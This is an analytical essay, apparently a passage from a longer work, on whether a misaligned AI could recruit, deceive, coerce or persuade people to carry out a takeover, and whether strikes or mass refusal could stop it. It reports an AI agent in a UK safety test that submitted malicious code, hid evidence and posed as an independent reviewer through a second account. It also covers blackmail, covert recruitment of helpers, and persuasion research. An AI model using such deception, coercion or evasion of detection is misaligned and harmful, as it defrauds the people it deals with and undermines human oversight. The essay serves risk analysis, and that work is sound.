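A proponent can add that an AI system could split a job among contractors who never meet. One firm makes a part, another stores it and a courier moves it, and none of them learns what the part is for. This is an advantage, but people who don't know the purpose of the work can't correct mistakes in it, a drawback that proponents seldom mention. Understanding AI used the example of a rocket in a discussion under one of its essays. A million fast AIs could design one much sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it, and it might fail because a supplier had given the wrong specifications for a part. The Stockholm café keeps going because the baristas know what a café is for. One of them said that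 Mona would have had a very hard time without him there to put things right, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an Israeli news report. Unwitting helpers in a hidden scheme would not have reported a mistake like the 120 useless eggs.

Money and identity checks are the most likely ways to expose a scheme that uses contractors. In Sweden, signing a contract or applying to an authority usually requires a personal electronic identity called BankID. The AI agent Mona couldn't get one, and ynet, citing the Swedish press, reports that it looked for ways around the requirement. In San Francisco, Andon Labs had to sign the shop's lease itself. These official acts leave a record and need a named person. But one person may be enough for many of them, because company law in many countries tolerates directors who lend their names to firms they know little about.

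Sellers can also refuse. Lichtenberg reports that when Fortune's journalists tested another of Andon Labs' agents, which was buying supplies for a conference, it turned down requests for firearms and rejected a forged letter on the hotel's letterhead. An AI system that tried to buy something dangerous might have to deal with another AI trained to refuse. Cost also limits the number of contractors. Luna's shop had lost $62,000 after four months, and an agent that loses money at that rate can't hire many people for long. A system that could earn reliably would not have this limit, but it could still hire strangers only for the kinds of work they sell to one another.

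### People whom the system deceives

A scheme that depends on deceiving people lasts only until someone checks the lie and finds it false. The best-documented case began in July 2026 with a test by AISI, the British institute that has measured how quickly AI models are improving at hacking. AISI gave AI agents open access to the internet and switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, wrongly inferred that it could reach its target through a real developer's software project. It proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

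Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the project's maintainer. The agent altered its code to hide the evidence, argued with him in public and kept pressing the maintainer to accept the change. It also opened a second account under another name, where it posed as an independent reviewer who had found the code useful. Demir told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI, and that the two accounts had made him doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change.

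The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) reports that AISI found problems in ten of 122 test runs across seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no real harm. It attributed the deception to agents following its instructions, so a system can start lying to strangers without having hostile aims.

The sceptic can fairly cite this case, because people noticed and the scheme failed. But Demir noticed only the code, not the AI, even while he was arguing with it. Code is also unusually easy to check, since anyone can run it somewhere safe and see what it does. A clerk who receives a plausible request to release a shipment has no equivalent test. The alarm came from a student who took the trouble to look, and a project with a less attentive audience might not have had one.

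Understanding AI argues that organisations are better than individuals at resisting attempts to extract information. It says that if a stranger started asking many people at one company oddly specific questions, the company would probably work out what was happening and tell its staff not to answer. One reader asked in reply whether large organisations had proved exceptionally good at resisting phishing, the fake messages that criminals use to steal passwords. They haven't, but phishing usually relies on one careless click, while extracting a company's practical knowledge would take many conversations with many people.

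Repeated attempts therefore help a plan that needs only one success and can act on it before anyone responds, but they would ruin a plan that has to stay hidden for a year. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of targets believe a lie and another 1% report it publicly. After 500 attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one person has believed it and the same chance that at least one has reported it. The outcome also depends on how persuasive AI systems are when people argue back, which experiments have measured directly.

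### Whether instructions can replace skill

Many dangerous projects need trained workers. Much of what these workers know is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing. If an AI's instructions could replace that knowledge, the AI could use people who understood nothing about the work, and they would be much less likely to recognise a dangerous plan.

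Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together stood in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices.

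Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A gap of that size could easily be chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. Its members also tended to get further before they failed. After the main result came in, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI help made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI help reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

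The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, but it is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into technicians. The participants' opinions also suggest that the AI's help was limited. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them something that written advice didn't. Participants who used the AI became less confident in it, while those in the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

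The result doesn't apply directly to an AI that gives the orders. In the trial, the beginners decided what to ask, and 40% of those with AI help never showed the models a picture of their work. An AI directing someone could require a picture at every step. But the trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real project would have to obtain without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested were more than a year old by October 2026.

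If instructions can't replace skill, an AI system can still hire people who already have it. But Lee's objection to his imaginary robot factory applies here too: recruits with the right skills would work out what they were building. Specialists are the people best able to recognise a dangerous project in their own field. Plenty of skilled work is ambiguous, and a machinist who makes parts from customers' drawings all day may see nothing odd in one more drawing. But the closer a job comes to the dangerous part of a plan, the less ambiguous it is likely to be, and at that point the system would need people willing to do the work knowing what it was for.

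### Coerced people and willing allies

A coerced person knows they are being forced, but may not know who or what is forcing them. Amodei lists blackmail among the behaviours that developers have already seen in AI models. With access to a company's email, a system could search thousands of inboxes for compromising secrets at almost no cost, and separate copies could watch each victim. A human blackmailer would soon run out of time to do this.

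An AI system that blackmails people into carrying out its instructions risks being exposed by them, because each victim has a reason to want the blackmail to end. Once a victim confesses to their employer or spouse, the system loses its hold over them, and they can take the messages to the police. Many victims stay silent out of shame, so blackmail may work on any given person, and it suits a plan that needs one official or technician with special access. Each additional victim makes it more likely that someone will confess.

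A willing ally knows roughly what the system is doing and helps anyway, perhaps for money or because they believe an AI would govern better than people do. Amodei wonders whether AI systems could found a new religion and convert millions, or "puppet" people by watching everything they do and telling them what to say. He presents these scenarios as speculation about what might go wrong even if no AI set out to attack anyone.

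The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is firmer evidence that some people will join a project of mass killing. A leading member with training in virology tried to produce biological weapons and failed, which Amodei attributes to a lack of expertise and resources. An AI system might supply the skill that the cult lacked. Karnofsky thinks that AI systems could find human allies on a much larger scale, enough to affect who controls territory, but a movement that large couldn't be kept secret.

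### How long accomplices keep a secret

Every knowing accomplice could report the scheme, so the risk of exposure rises with the number of accomplices. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of ever reporting it and decides independently of the others. The chance that *n* accomplices all stay silent is then 0.999ⁿ. The 0.1% is only an illustration, so the table also shows the results for 0.01% and 1%.

| Knowing accomplices | Nobody reports, if each has a 0.01% chance of doing so | If each has a 0.1% chance | If each has a 1% chance |
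|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |

If each accomplice has a 0.1% chance of revealing the plan, a hundred would probably keep it secret and ten thousand almost certainly wouldn't. This supports the sceptic, because a plan that needs many people to understand it and keep it secret would almost certainly leak unless they were extraordinarily loyal. The argument is much weaker against a plan that needs only twenty people.

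Nobody knows how likely an accomplice is to expose a plot. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes used conspiracies that had come to light to estimate the chance at about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, ten thousand people would have a two-in-three chance of keeping a secret for a decade. The estimate is probably too low for real accomplices, because his headcounts included many employees who may have known nothing about the conspiracy.

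The assumption that people decide independently also matters. If a cult of ten thousand is equally likely to be completely loyal, in which case nobody would report, or to consist of people who each have a 0.2% chance of reporting, the average chance per person is still 0.1%. But the chance that nobody reports is about 50% instead of 0.005%. An AI system that chose its allies carefully or watched them closely might end up with something like the loyal group. A report also only helps if someone believes it. Demir's warning worked because the maintainer took it seriously, and someone who tells the police that a computer is blackmailing them may find it harder to be believed.

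The calculation doesn't apply to unwitting helpers, because they have nothing to report. If ten thousand warehouse pickers each see only the next box, they are hardly more likely to expose a scheme than a hundred pickers would be. The risk to the scheme comes from anyone who can see many of the boxes at once, since one such person could quickly expose all of it. A firm that wants to catch a rogue system therefore gains little from having more pickers, and a good deal from keeping a few people whose job is to look at the whole pattern of orders.

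It also does not apply where people have openly put an AI in charge. Luna's employees know that their boss is an AI, and this has been in the news, so they have no secret to give away. Whether people in that position could refuse together is a separate question from whether they would notice that the system had begun to pursue something other than what its owners wanted. Noticing is easy only when the owners' aim is easy to measure. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit. The agent approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close, and the result was visible in the accounts within months. A ministry that asked an AI to look after the public interest would have no such accounts to check.

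## What persuasion experiments show about recruiting people

A picker or courier who never learns what a job is for needs no unusual persuading. An AI system has to persuade people when a job needs someone who understands it, or when many people might otherwise object. Its persuasion could have four different aims: changing someone's opinion, such as on whether governments should restrict AI; getting a single payment or act, such as a signature; getting sustained help from someone who risks a job or a prison sentence by giving it; or keeping a whole population passive while the system does something they would normally resist.

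Researchers have measured the first of these many times and the second several times. No published experiment seems to have measured the third or the fourth, so claims about them are extrapolations.

### Changing an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest study. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each exchanged messages for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. On average, they moved 9.4 points toward the AI's position compared with people who had no such conversation. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

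In a companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an upcoming national election in the United States, Canada or Poland. Likely Trump voters moved about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved about ten. These shifts are larger than video adverts usually produce, and roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

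Neither study compared the AI with skilled human persuaders, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, then had a text conversation with an AI or a human without knowing which. The baseline was a conversation with an AI about a neutral topic. To find skilled persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to take part. They also recruited professional canvassers and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

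| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Without limits, the AI wrote nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers held it to messages of about 50 words, sent at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

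The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from the number of claims it made. Unrestricted, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against about 12 under the limits, and the number of claims predicted how much people were persuaded, whether a human or an AI made them. An AI that has to speak on the telephone, or pass its words through a human manager, would probably lose most of this lead because nobody can listen that fast. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion, and many copies could make calls at once.

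It mattered little whether the claims were true. In the 2026 experiments, people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would get nearly 30% of its claims wrong, compared with an average of 16%.

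False claims don't seem to be what persuades people, though. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, made the same point in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of good ones. An honest system would persuade people about as well as a dishonest one, but lying would do the dishonest system little harm within a single conversation.

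These shifts mostly fade. In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues followed up with participants from the opinion experiments, and 2,782 of them re-rated their views, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI systems can clearly change opinions in writing, and do it better than experts, but little of the effect of one conversation remains after ten months. Nobody has tested whether weekly conversations would sustain the effect.

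### Getting one payment or act

It matters less that persuasion fades when a system needs only a single act, because the person can do it before the effect wears off. In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and others with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

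Signing a petition is free but requires a name and an email address. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition, and told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. People who talked with a persuasive model were more likely to sign than those who had a neutral chat, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

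The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue changed opinions effectively but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Asking for a series of small commitments, or helping people plan when and how they would act, produced more signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A system looking for helpers might therefore do better to find sympathisers and prompt them to act than to convert opponents.

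Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found a similar gap between belief and action. Models could persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, but this had little effect on the mock social media posts participants then wrote.

None of this required people to act against their own interests. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It reports a quiz experiment in which participants earned money for correct answers while a partner sometimes argued for wrong ones. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone as a comparison group. Participants chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a person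 did. On the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, participants got 55% right, while people working alone averaged 70%.

A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not beat the human persuaders overall, although it was better at deceiving. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise attributes much of the variation between earlier studies to context. Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude won partly by sounding certain, because it used more words like "completely" and "totally". But in the contest with the debaters, the AI won while using fewer such words than its human rivals. Confidence may have mattered more in the quiz because a two-option question leaves less room for evidence than a policy debate does.

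The largest effect came from a shopping task. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22% of those using ordinary search, which is about the rate expected from random choice. Most people care little which book they take home, so the choice was easy to steer. But delegation consists largely of similar choices, in which somebody asks for help and accepts a reasonable suggestion. The evidence is strong that AI systems can get people to do things that take little effort and that they have no reason to resist.

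### Attention, suspicion and competing voices

A persuader first has to get people's attention, but the experiments paid people to take part. In survey experiments with 10,417 people, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found their chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. To test whether people would talk to a chatbot outside a survey, they then advertised on Meta's platforms, offering a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 wrote more than one message.

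By one estimate, a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it won over, against $100 for video adverts, but a campaign would soon run out of people willing to talk to it. The comparison is rough, since it assumes that chatbots work as well in real life as in a survey and that adverts work only a hundredth as well. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison of seven newer models, the chatbots did beat campaign adverts, but that doesn't make people more willing to start a conversation with one.

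How easily a hostile AI could get people's attention depends on which products it controls. A system that has to approach strangers would find it difficult, but one running inside a popular assistant would have little trouble, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

The participants had also agreed to take part, and in the *Nature* study they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. People who would never sign up might react differently. But knowing that they are talking to an AI seems to give people little protection. Chen and colleagues' chatbot changed opinions equally well whether it introduced itself as an AI or pretended to be human. Doubts about the AI's motives protect them more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people found a model less persuasive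 after a warning that it was politically biased. A system that the public came to distrust would probably lose some of its influence.

No one in these conversations argued the other side. In a real dispute, people would also hear from opponents, journalists and friends, and the opponents would have their own chatbots. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections undid the effect of the conspiracy conversations, and that instructing a model to be accurate greatly weakened its ability to mislead. But corrections don't help if they never reach people, which is a worry where AI systems also run the channels that would carry them. Instructing a model to be accurate works only if the model follows the instruction.

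Tailoring arguments to each person, which proponents often say an AI could do, has added little so far. In the *Science* experiments, giving models people's views and personal details increased the models' persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no sign that targeted messages beat one generic message. The results in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* are more favourable to tailoring, but still modest. The amount participants would give a politician who used matching messages differed by about $2 in $100 between people with a large difference in how liberal they were.

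These experiments used questionnaire answers, however. A system with access to years of people's email would also know about their debts and grudges, and could use this knowledge to decide whom to approach. None of the experiments tested this advantage, which is different from knowing how to phrase the argument.

### Sustained help at personal risk

The most serious objection to applying this research to recruitment is that the experiments involved low stakes. Giving away a £1 bonus is very different from disabling a safety system and lying to the police about it. Direct evidence is unlikely ever to come from an experiment, because no ethics committee would let researchers try to talk someone into a serious crime.

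The limited experimental evidence on repeated contact supports scepticism about AI's ability to recruit people. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, then lost about a point with each further question, while the humans held steady. People who saw through one of its false arguments followed its advice 60% of the time afterwards, down from 73%. Seeing through a human partner's argument made no significant difference. A recruit who is taking risks would have far more reason and time than a quiz taker to look for signs of deception.

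Long relationships with chatbots might instead make people easier to persuade. Chen and colleagues expect this to happen as users come to trust chatbots and grow attached to them, although their own experiments involved only one conversation. The evidence on such attachments is mostly observational and much weaker than the experimental evidence, because lonely or devoted people choose to spend more time with chatbots. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

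People have also acted on these attachments. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Complaining online takes little effort, but these users campaigned for the model without any prompting from it.

A graver case dates from December 2021, when Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, which encouraged him. The chatbot probably didn't give him the idea, since he had earlier applied for jobs that would have brought him close to the royal family, and he was mentally ill. His case is an example of self-selection. The chatbot, which was far cruder than today's, can't be shown to have turned an ordinary person into an attacker, but it did nothing to stop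 someone who was already moving towards an attack.

Such cases matter because a system recruiting helpers doesn't need to persuade the average person, and we can infer little from the experiments' averages about the most susceptible person in ten thousand. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 would agree to something dangerous after a conversation. Finding that person would take about 10,000 conversations, more than a human recruiter could realistically hold. Chen and colleagues put the computing cost of a conversation at about five cents, which comes to about $500. Even at the $2.64 per conversation that they spent on adverts and payments, the total would be about $26,000.

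Any of the other 9,999 people could report a criminal proposal. A careful system would start with harmless talk and make its proposal only to people who seemed receptive, perhaps after asking them for small favours, like the commitments that worked in the petition experiments. That would cut the number of dangerous conversations from thousands to perhaps a few dozen. But the system would have to judge people correctly, and it could mistake an undercover police officer for a willing recruit.

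The evidence therefore doesn't show whether an AI could win this kind of help. Proponents can reasonably say that a plan needing five helpers can't be ruled out just because most people would refuse. A plan needing thousands would probably still leak.

### Keeping a population passive

Unlike recruitment, mass compliance depends on persuading the average person. If a system needs a country's voters or workforce to tolerate it, winning over one person in 10,000 is not enough.

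The immediate effects look large enough to be useful. In the contest with the debaters, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans. But opposition to a system that was harming people would probably be stronger than opposition to a policy proposal in a survey, and people would have daily reminders of the harm. An average shift of two points after ten months could matter in a close referendum, but it wouldn't calm the public if pension payments had stopped.

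Keeping people passive is easier in one respect, since they only have to carry on as they are. The petition experiments measured how well AI can get people to act, but nobody has measured how well it can stop them from acting. A system might persuade opponents that a problem is complicated, or that somebody else is dealing with it. People could hear this from the same assistant every day, so it would matter less that the effect of any single conversation fades.

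Such a campaign would be much harder to hide than recruiting five people. Journalists and regulators could ask the assistant the same question thousands of times and look for a slant, and rival companies would have a strong incentive to publish what they found. A slant in what the assistant leaves out would be harder to spot, particularly if few people still followed the subject closely.

In the gradual case, though, an AI system might not need to persuade anyone to stay passive, because people tolerate a great deal from services, such as banks, that work well and are inconvenient to replace. This makes widespread passivity plausible, but the persuasion experiments add little support for it. They measured how much people shift in response to arguments, and people who have stopped paying attention can stay passive without hearing any.

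## Whether people could withdraw their work or switch the systems off

Whether people would stay passive matters only if they could achieve something by acting. While AI systems depend on people for physical work, those who object can stop doing that work or get someone to turn the systems off. The sceptic relies on both when claiming that enough people would refuse.

### Why rulers need the people they rule

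Political writers argued long before computers that refusal could defeat any ruler. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie wrote that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him. If they stopped supporting him, he would fall like a huge statue without its base, and they would not need to attack him. Two centuries later, the philosopher David Hume wondered in *Of the First Principles of Government* at how easily the few govern the many. He reasoned that because the governed always have force on their side, the most despotic governments, as well as free ones, have only opinion to support them.

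The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on the same idea. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (Martin, 1989) summarises his view that a ruler's power comes from sources such as authority, skilled people, material resources and the ability to punish, all of which depend on the obedience of the ruled. Even punishment has limits, because shooting men who refuse to dig a ditch does not get the ditch dug.

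This theory fits an AI system without robots better than it fits most human rulers. Hume's despots could use weapons themselves, but the system would need people for every arrest, delivery and repair that connected machines could not carry out. If Sharp is right, it would lose its power once enough people stopped obeying.

Sharp also listed reasons people obey, including habit, fear, a sense of duty, self-interest, lack of confidence and indifference to most orders. If an AI system paid people on time and gave sensible instructions, habit and indifference alone could lead them to do much of what it asked.

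Martin admires Sharp's theory as a tool for activists but thinks it works best when there is an obvious oppressor, such as Hitler or Stalin. In a bureaucracy nearly everyone has both a boss and subordinates, so it is hard to say who the ruler is. Workers are also divided by pay, skill, gender and ethnicity, and many of them benefit from the system that exploits them. These criticisms apply more strongly to AI-run firms, where staff might disagree about whether the AI, its owners or its customers were to blame for an order they disliked.

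### The record of mass non-cooperation

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) provides the best-known evidence that refusal works. It compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede, and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than twice as often as violent ones. With data up to 2019, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) put the success rates at 51% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones. The explanation is that more people can join a peaceful movement, and a large, varied movement is more likely to win over people on whom the regime depends. In Serbia in 2000, for instance, the security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators.

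The data probably miss some failures. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, points out that history books usually record failed wars but may leave out failed peaceful campaigns. An earlier researcher had listed 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Dworschak re-ran the eight main statistical models in the 2011 book and found that nonviolence had no statistically significant effect in three of them. On average, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough to overturn the main result. He concludes that the evidence is inconclusive, not that civil resistance fails. For people facing an AI system without soldiers, the 51% success rate would matter more than the comparison with violence, and missing failures would make that rate too high.

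Recent campaigns have also done worse. Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, and that average peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%. Chenoweth blames the movements' own habits more than smarter responses by governments. Organisers rely on marches, which are easy to arrange online, and neglect general strikes, which do more damage to the economy. Organising online also makes it easier for the authorities to watch organisers.

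A campaign's success seems to depend on who takes part as well as how many. *Striking it Free?* (2017) found that campaigns were more likely to succeed in the short term, and less likely to fail, when national trade unions joined. The study attributes this partly to the leverage union members have because the state depends on the networks they belong to. This favours the sceptic, because under digital-only delegation everything would depend on the physical workers. But the campaigns in these studies had a government or occupier to remove, and their supporters knew what victory would look like. People who disliked how AI systems ran their economy might not agree on what to remove or what would count as victory.

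### Replacing the people who might refuse

Two works from 2025 argue that AI weakens this check by making people's cooperation unnecessary. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about people using AI to seize power. Even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and other workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate, but an AI workforce could be loyal to a single person. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival state buys robots to replace soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. The robots later obey an illegal order. After a coup, strikes might achieve nothing because AI systems could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could replace his own supporters with AI too.

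Davidson and colleagues state that they assume AI can do physical as well as cognitive work, including the work of soldiers and manual labourers. Without that assumption, their argument about strikes mostly fails. They put knowledge workers at 20–30% of the global labour force, so software could not directly replace the other 70–80%, such as dockers, if they went on strike.

The part about coups holds up better, because coups have never needed many people. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. AI systems could help a plotter choose those battalions, watch them for disloyalty and take over any drones the army already had. Some soldiers would still have to agree, but they would be taking orders from a human commander they already obeyed. Davidson and colleagues add that the plotter's AI systems might have hidden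 aims and later seize power for themselves.

A government that replaced only its office workers with AI would lose many of the people best placed to object, as would a firm with AI managers. In the 1973 "Saturday Night Massacre", which Davidson and colleagues cite, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. They could refuse because they understood what the order was for. An AI system in their place might have issued the dismissal.

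Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over economies and states without a coup or a hostile AI. In their account, economies and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, boycotting or striking, and partly because they need people to run, and so have to keep them reasonably well. The second influence is easy to miss because every known society has had it. Both weaken as competition pushes firms and governments to put AI systems in charge. They compare the result to states that live on oil money, whose governments have less reason to listen to citizens because they don't need their taxes. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Police might also use software that predicts unrest to stop protests before they put any pressure on the government.

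Their worst outcomes depend on AI replacing physical workers too. Until then a government still needs nurses, drivers and line repairers, and has to keep them healthy and willing to work. A simplified chart in the paper shows wages rising for a time as automation spreads, then collapsing before automation is complete. If that is right, physical workers could have the most bargaining power during the years when AI does only digital work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If robotics stalled, the process would stop with people still doing much of the work.

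However, manual workers would face new competition. If 25 in every 100 workers lost office jobs to AI and looked for physical work, there would be one newcomer for every three existing manual workers. An employer could use the newcomers to break a strike of warehouse pickers within days, though not a strike of high-voltage electricians, whose skills take years to learn. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers and kept a reduced schedule of flights going with supervisors and military staff. AI would let employers replace strikers in most jobs at a screen, and the people it displaced could fill in for strikers in physical jobs.

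A government can depend on people's labour without listening to them. In several Gulf oil states, migrants do most of the physical work, but they can't vote, and many risk losing the right to stay if they lose their jobs. If physical workers remain necessary, the claim that AI would end ordinary people's political influence is too strong, but they could still have very little influence.

### A stoppage in a city's food supply

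Workers can use their leverage only if enough of them act together. According to Chenoweth, when the workers who keep food and transport moving stop work, governments find it very hard to combat the stoppage without a public backlash. For example, Brazilian lorry drivers stopped work in May 2018 over the price of diesel. Supermarkets and petrol stations ran short of supplies, and within about ten days the government agreed to cut the price.

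Suppose 1,000 people deliver a city's food, and AI systems set their shifts and routes and pay their wages. The workers come to think these systems are doing harm and want the company to remove them. The company can cover for up to 399 absent workers with overtime and new routes, so a stoppage succeeds only if at least 400 join.

One driver is deciding whether to take part. Her choice will hardly affect the total, so she has to guess what the others will do. If the stoppage succeeds, joining would leave her £1,000 better off, counting her colleagues' respect and a stronger position at work. If it fails, joining would cost her £3,000 in lost wages and perhaps her job. She gains on average by joining if *p* × £1,000 is more than (1 − *p*) × £3,000, where *p* is the chance of success, so she has to be more than 75% sure that at least 400 people will stop.

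All 1,000 workers could therefore want the AI systems gone and still turn up for work, because each expects the others to. If each expected many others to stop work, they would all stop. The AI systems can influence this choice without changing anyone's opinion of them, most simply through pay. The amounts in the table are invented, but the reasoning holds for other amounts.

| What changes | How sure of success the driver must be before she joins |
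|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| A strike fund repays her £2,000 if the stoppage fails | 50% |
| Anyone who keeps working gets a £500 bonus | 88% |
| The strike fund and the £500 bonus together | 75% |
| Anyone who keeps working gets a £1,000 bonus | She never gains by joining |

Paying the £1,000 bonus to all 1,000 workers would cost £1 million, less than a city of a million people spends on food in a day. The law can also leave workers worse off if a strike fails. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, notes that US employers can permanently replace strikers in some cases, and that strikers in most states can't claim unemployment benefit.

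The driver's family also eats the food she delivers. Her children would face empty shops whether or not she joined the stoppage, so the shortage gives her little private reason to work, but it would make her and her neighbours want the stoppage to end. Suspending strikers' grocery accounts or delaying their final pay, if the AI systems did so, would affect her own choice much more. Martin notes that communities that can feed and shelter themselves are better able to resist, and few cities can do that. The workers might instead keep delivering from paper lists and refuse only the AI's orders. This would keep the public on their side, but someone would have to know what each shop needed without using the software.

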